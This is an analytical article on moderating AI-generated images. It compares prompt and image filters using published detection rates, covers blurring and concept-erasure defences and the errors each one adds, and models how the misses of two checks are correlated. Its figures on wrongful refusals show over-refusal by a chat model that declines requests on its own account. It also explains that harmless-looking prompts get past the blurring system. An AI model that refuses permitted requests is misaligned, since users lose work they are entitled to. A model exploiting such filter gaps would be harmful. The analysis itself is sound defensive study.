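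Someone has to read the whole post to apply this rule, just as the filter used the rest of the request to determine what the red liquid was for. The rule should spare nearly everyone who uses the aubergine emoji when writing about cooking. The company also wanted to prevent offers, rather than a particular appearance. The emoji is only a clue to the meaning of the words beside it, so a text filter may do better here than an image filter.

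It is hard to decide what counts as an indirect offer. According to the rule, people typically make one by providing a method of contact. But a farmer might advertise aubergines with the aubergine emoji and a phone number, and a filter that checked only for those two things would remove the advertisement. To avoid this mistake, the filter or a moderator would have to recognise that the farmer is selling vegetables.

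Users had little to help them predict such decisions, since the new terms did not list the emoji they covered (*Facebook, Instagram ban 'sexual' use of emoji*, 2019). A published list would have been clearer, but people could have switched to other symbols, and an emoji can gain or lose a sexual meaning faster than a company rewrites its rules. Street (2019) called the changes censorship, partly because the rules also stopped people from linking to their own pages on paid sites such as OnlyFans. None of this coverage gives the number of harmless posts the company removed.

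The Independent's *Facebook and Instagram censor 'sexual' emoji* reports that the same rules forbade people to cover nudity in a picture with an emoji. An emoji pasted onto a photograph is part of the picture and no longer a character with a code, so a text filter that reads only the caption cannot detect it.

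## How well does checking the picture itself work?

An image filter can detect gore that the prompt never mentioned. Its error rate depends on how well it recognises what a picture shows and on what the rule counts as a violation.

### Depiction or appearance?

A rule against violent pictures can apply to what a picture depicts or to what it looks like. A still from a film murder depicts violence, even though nobody was hurt. A photo of syrup spilled across a kitchen floor may look much the same, but it doesn't depict violence. A rule about depiction prohibits only the film still, but a rule about appearance also prohibits the syrup photo if it looks enough like the still.

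OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free filter that other companies can use. It defines violence as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". This definition makes no exception for staged injuries, so a company that wants to allow stills from horror films would have to add one.

A filter that judges what a picture depicts comes closer to what people object to, and it doesn't block harmless pictures, such as one of spilled red syrup that looks like blood. But the filter has to work out what is happening, which a single picture may not show. If the picture is generated, anyone can claim that the red liquid is syrup.

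The argument for judging a picture by its appearance is that people see it before they read the caption, so the shock depends on how it looks. A filter can also apply this rule using only the pixels. But harmless look-alikes would then break the rule too. Blocking the syrup would no longer count as a false positive, even though the person who posted it would still have a harmless picture blocked.

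Laws on imitation guns also regulate appearance. Britain's Violent Crime Reduction Act 2006 restricts the manufacture, import and sale of imitations that look indistinguishable from real firearms. Someone facing such a gun may have to react before finding out what it is. Even so, the law makes exceptions for uses such as museums, theatre and film. The need to react quickly is a weaker reason for judging pictures by appearance, because a moderator usually has time to look again.

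Some rules depend on neither what a picture depicts nor how it looks. The policies for OpenAI's video generator forbid using a person's likeness without permission, but a picture doesn't show whether the person gave it. OpenAI's *Sora 2* acknowledges that some misuse is "more contextual" and requires additional information. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that a bioweapons expert examined generated infographics and found a few accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances. An infographic full of errors could look just as convincing, so a filter would have to check the information as well as the picture.

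### Which errors does each defence address?

Services can add several defences to a text filter, and each can introduce errors of its own.

| Defence | Error it addresses | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Check the finished picture | Harmless words lead to a forbidden picture | Flags harmless look-alikes |
| Judge the prompt and picture together | Either one is ambiguous alone | Words suggest something that isn't in the picture |
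| Train the filter on look-alikes | Flags toys, statues or stage blood | May miss real things that resemble the new examples |
| Change how the model generates pictures | The model produces forbidden pictures | Spoils pictures of similar things |
| Have people review flagged pictures | Mistakes by the automatic checks | Reviewers may expect to see what the software reported |

Judging words and pictures together matters most when people upload a picture for editing, because the same instruction can be harmless with a cartoon and harmful with a photograph of a real person. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a combined analysis of the prompt and the uploaded picture, and a check of the result. But words can also mislead a model about what is in a picture, as the false presuppositions in *PVFH-Bench* did. A joint check might avoid some of these errors by identifying what is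 in the picture before processing the prompt.

The evidence for training on look-alikes comes mostly from text. To improve an earlier version of its filter, OpenAI wrote insulting template sentences and used either a group of people or an object, such as a "black blanket", as the subject. The resulting sentences have nearly the same wording, but only the ones about people are hateful. Adding 69,000 such examples raised the filter's average score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 (a perfect classifier scores 1).

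The equivalent for pictures would be training on matched pairs, such as a real gun and a toy one in the same hand and light. Cohen and colleagues found a direction in CLIP's embeddings that runs from real objects to look-alikes, which suggests that some models already contain information that such training could use. OpenAI doesn't say whether it has tried this. Its filter checks pictures for six of its 13 categories, including violence, but the published accuracy figures are for text only.

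A filter can also work directly from a written rule. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that reads a policy and reasons about whether content violates it. A company could then switch from judging depiction to judging appearance by rewriting the policy instead of relabelling thousands of examples. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better, and that reasoning can take a lot of time and computing power.

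Human reviewers can't look at everything, so some classifiers rank pictures for them. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists one from Google that gives each picture a priority for review. A mistaken score then wastes only some of a reviewer's time. The reviewer's decision also has to take effect, and at Kenwood High School and Discord it didn't.

### How many forbidden pictures do the checks catch?

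ChatGPT Images 2.0 checks the prompt before generating a picture and then checks the result. OpenAI tested both checks with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and recorded what each would have caught. It ran the test in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the model can reason and search the web before producing a picture.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
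| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The image check did better than the prompt check in both modes. In thinking mode, the prompt check found less than half of the forbidden pictures. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn forbidden requests into safe pictures. Perhaps the model did this mainly with openly forbidden requests, so the forbidden pictures it still made came from prompts that were harder to judge.

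The prompt check was still useful. In standard mode, it caught 60 of the 87 forbidden pictures that the image check missed.

OpenAI also reports that more than 99% of the outputs in each mode were safe. That figure depends heavily on the generator, since 78% of the pictures it made in standard mode broke no rule. The detection rates in the table are a better measure of the checks.

These are OpenAI's measurements of its own system, and they don't show how often ordinary users get forbidden pictures. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus determined whether it broke the rules. If the grader mistakes a gory picture for a harmless one, that picture isn't counted as a violation, so missing it doesn't lower either check's score.

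In the tests for ChatGPT Images 2.5, the two new models showed a forbidden picture for 1.09% and 1.41% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new models and the old one. The earlier test implies a rate of about 0.9% for Images 2.0, so figures from different system cards aren't directly comparable.

The rate also varied with the kind of rule. For the better of the new models, it was 0.52% for sexual content and 0.64% for violence and gore, but 2.86% for prompts about wrongdoing. One possible reason is that nudity and wounds are visible, while wrongdoing often depends on what someone intends to do with the picture. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for Images 2.6, so these results don't cover the company's newest generator.

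### How many harmless requests do they refuse?

Neither the 2.0 nor the 2.5 system card gives a rate of wrongful refusals, which matters because a service could catch every forbidden picture by refusing all requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which introduced an older generator, reports both missed forbidden pictures and wrongful refusals. OpenAI built the automatic evaluation for those tests from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards.

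With checks on the prompt and the output, the system avoided producing forbidden content 95.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse requests itself, the system avoided forbidden content 97.1% of the time but wrongly refused 14.4% of the time.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common forbidden requests are and how much worse a miss is than a wrongful refusal. If the first figure applies to forbidden requests and the second to allowed ones, letting the chat model refuse stops 1.6 more of every 100 forbidden requests but wrongly refuses 8.5 more of every 100 allowed ones. If both kinds of request are equally common, the extra refusals are worthwhile only if a miss is more than 5.3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If 1% of requests are forbidden, a miss has to be more than about 526 times as bad.

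Ordinary users were probably affected less. The testers were looking for weak points, so even their allowed requests probably came closer to breaking the rules than most people's do.

### Blurring part of a picture instead of blocking it

Most image filters either show a picture or block it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, describe a system that tries to blur only the forbidden parts. They built it for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model that creates a picture by removing random noise step by step. They tested it only on nudity.

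The system works as follows:

1. Convert the prompt into a CLIP embedding. A small network then adjusts the embedding to separate harmful prompts more clearly from harmless ones.
2. Find the 11 closest examples in a stored set of harmful prompts and the 11 closest in a harmless set. A second small network turns these comparisons into a safety score.
3. If the score suggests that the prompt is harmless, show the picture unchanged.
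4. Otherwise, generate a provisional picture that the user doesn't see, and divide its compressed representation into patches.
5. Disturb one patch at a time and measure how much less the picture resembles the harmful examples.
6. Blur the areas where the disturbance made the most difference.

If *r* is a weighted average of the closest harmful examples, *x* the provisional picture and *x*<sub>ij</sub> the picture with one patch disturbed, the score for that patch is

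$$\Delta_{ij}=\max\{0,\;S(x,r)-S(x_{ij},r)\}$$

where *S* is a similarity based on CLIP. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the provisional picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the harmful examples. If disturbing one patch lowers it to 0.22 and disturbing another lowers it to 0.29, the patches score 0.08 and 0.01, so the system is more likely to blur the first.

Returning an edited picture reveals less about the filter than a refusal does, which makes it harder to find the filter's limits by trial and error. But a harmless user may get a blurred picture without knowing why. Weibo's unannounced search filtering has the same drawback.

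This design has part of a text filter's weakness, because the system examines the picture only if the prompt looks suspicious. If a harmless-looking prompt produces a forbidden picture, the system shows it unchanged. At the cut-off Zhang and colleagues chose, between 1% and 6% of the adversarial prompts in each of four collections got past the first stage this way.

To measure the results, Zhang and colleagues used detection software to count exposed body parts with and without each defence.

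| Defence | Reduction in exposed body parts across four sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| Existing image filter for Stable Diffusion | 71–75% |
| ESD, which removes the concept from the model | 64–85% |
| SafeGen, which suppresses explicit areas during generation | 93–99% |
| Disciplined Diffusion | 97–99.7% |

These percentages measure the reduction in exposed body parts, not the share of pictures made safe. If 100 pictures each showed three exposed body parts and a defence removed two from each, the reduction would be 67%, but every picture would still contain nudity. By another measure, 14% to 24% of the adversarial prompts still led to a harmful picture, depending on the prompts and the cut-off. That measure used the existing image filter from the table to classify the pictures. When used as a defence, the filter had left more than a quarter of the exposed body parts, so its classifications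 aren't very reliable either.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile. The full system removed 99.5% of the exposed body parts in the main comparison but only 92.8% in a later test on what appears to be the same set of prompts. In that later test, a version that blocked every suspicious prompt removed only 74.5%, although the system had classified at least 98% of such prompts as suspicious. Zhang and colleagues also describe edited pictures in which the figures are fully clothed, which blurring alone can't produce. The exact percentages deserve little weight until someone else repeats the tests.

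The system seems to have done little damage to ordinary pictures. The pictures it generated from 25,000 everyday captions matched those captions almost as well as the unmodified model's did, with an average CLIP score of 24.45 compared with 24.56. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how many harmless prompts the system treated as suspicious, and everyday captions probably include few difficult cases, such as nude statues.

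### What else disappears when a model forgets cats?

Concept removal, also called concept erasure, changes a text-to-image model so that it can no longer produce a particular thing, which leaves less for a filter to catch. But models use the same internal features for many things, so removing one thing can make the model worse at producing others.

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested five methods for removing concepts from Stable Diffusion. After removing a concept, such as "cat", they asked the model for the concept itself, synonyms such as "kitten", and look-alikes such as tigers and cheetahs. They used CLIP to check whether each picture showed what the prompt named. The table gives the averages for ten removed concepts.

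| Method | Removed concept still recognised | Synonyms still recognised | Look-alikes still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |

An ideal method would have low figures in the first two columns and a high one in the third. Four of the methods lowered the figure for look-alikes by about 20 percentage points. UCE barely changed that figure but left the removed concept recognisable in 42% of pictures. In one example, a model with "cat" removed produced a picture with no tiger when asked for a tiger on a rocky outcrop.

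Amara and colleagues combine the three columns in a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of its parts is low. If *T*, *S* and *L* are the percentages for the removed concept, its synonyms and its look-alikes, then

$$H=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{100-T}+\dfrac{1}{100-S}+\dfrac{1}{L}}$$

Receler scores highest, at 77.6, and UCE lowest, at 49.3. The score gives more weight to preventing forbidden pictures than to protecting look-alikes, because two of its three parts measure removal. A service more concerned about wrongful refusals could reasonably prefer UCE.

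Similar appearance may not be the main cause of the damage, since cats and tigers are also close in meaning. The researchers also took pairs that people often name together, such as the sun and the moon, removed one and tested the other. Recognition of the other fell by about 19 percentage points on average across the five methods, slightly more than the 16 for look-alikes.

Instructing a method to preserve look-alikes, in this case tigers and panthers, while removing cats improved pictures of the protected animals, though some distortions remained. But as more protected animals were added, the cat gradually reappeared. In this model, at least, "cat" doesn't seem to be a separate part that a method can remove cleanly.

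Other researchers have tried to choose more carefully which concepts to protect. *CRCE* (2025) uses a language model to list related concepts to remove and others to keep, but a list based on meaning could still leave out things that only look similar. Some methods use reference pictures as well as words. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that these methods can also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose, which it calls "visual entanglement", and that most benchmarks do little to test for this.

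*Concept Corrector* (2025) describes a method that uses images to remove a concept during generation. The method left nudity, birds, couches and two painters' styles in fewer than 5% of pictures. Two rival methods did as well or better on nudity and one of the styles, but considerably damaged the model's other pictures.

These comparisons depend on which model scores the images. Researchers usually rely on a classifier to decide whether the removed concept is still there, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). If the classifier confuses cats with tigers, its mistakes affect both the removal score and the damage score. In Amara and colleagues' study, UCE had the best score for look-alikes and AdvUnlearn the worst when CLIP was used. When a vision-language model answered questions about whether objects were present, AdvUnlearn scored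 83.1%, UCE 80.3% and the original model 89.0%. The second test covered fewer concepts, so the change of scoring model may not explain the whole difference.

People could see the damage too. Eleven volunteers from the researchers' institution compared pictures of concepts that the methods were not supposed to remove, and they tended to prefer the original model's pictures, even over those from UCE.

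### When does a second check help?

An image filter has to recognise what a picture shows, so look-alikes can mislead it as they mislead other models. It is therefore not a complete solution, but it can still be useful alongside a text filter if the two tend to miss different things.

If *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of forbidden pictures that two checks miss, then the share that both miss is

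$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains.

For ChatGPT Images 2.0 in standard mode, the image check missed 12.7% of forbidden pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%, while 3.9% got past both checks. That last figure would have been 2.9% if their misses had been independent, and 12.7% if the prompt check had missed everything the image check missed. The correlation between their misses was about 0.08 in standard mode and only about 0.02 in thinking mode.

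These results support using both checks, but the test may make their errors look more independent than they are. OpenAI designed the prompts to produce forbidden pictures, so the wording may have revealed more than ordinary requests would. The AI grader might also miss some of the same forbidden pictures as the image check, in which case the test would not count some pictures that got past both checks.

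A second check can also increase wrongful refusals. Suppose each of two checks catches 90% of forbidden pictures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (these numbers are invented).

| Rule | If errors are independent | If both make exactly the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either check objects | catches 99%, wrongly blocks 4% | catches 90%, wrongly blocks 2% |
| Block only if both object | catches 81%, wrongly blocks 0.04% | catches 90%, wrongly blocks 2% |

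The first rule suits harms so serious that extra refusals are acceptable. The second suits actions such as permanent bans, where a false positive is especially harmful. If both checks make the same errors, neither rule improves on a single check.

Different image checks are likely to miss the same forbidden pictures when those pictures look like something harmless. Suppose that 5% of forbidden pictures do, and that two checks both miss all of them. Each check also misses 5% of the other forbidden pictures, independently, so it misses about 9.8% overall. If all their errors were independent, both checks would miss the same picture about 1% of the time. In this example, they both miss 5.2% of forbidden pictures, nearly all of which look harmless. A third check of the same kind would hardly reduce this.

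It therefore helps to combine checks that use different information or learned from different examples. The networks that van Dyck and colleagues trained on the same photographs shared many more errors with each other than with people, which suggests a person would be a better second check than another similar network. Showing reviewers some pictures without the software's verdict might help keep their judgments independent.

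Unlike adding a second check, adding a defence that changes the picture can alter what each defence has to work with. Disciplined Diffusion removed 99.5% of exposed body parts on its own, but between 94.8% and 98.2% when Zhang and colleagues combined it with two methods that act inside the generating model. They don't explain the decrease, but the other methods may have made the remaining nudity harder for the blurring stage to locate.

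Companies that buy filters often can't tell whether two products would make different errors. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two kinds of classifiers for child sexual abuse material. Some learn from confirmed examples, while others infer abuse from indirect signs such as estimated age. The two kinds fail in different ways, but according to the article, buyers usually can't find out which kind a vendor uses or how often the classifier misses abuse material.
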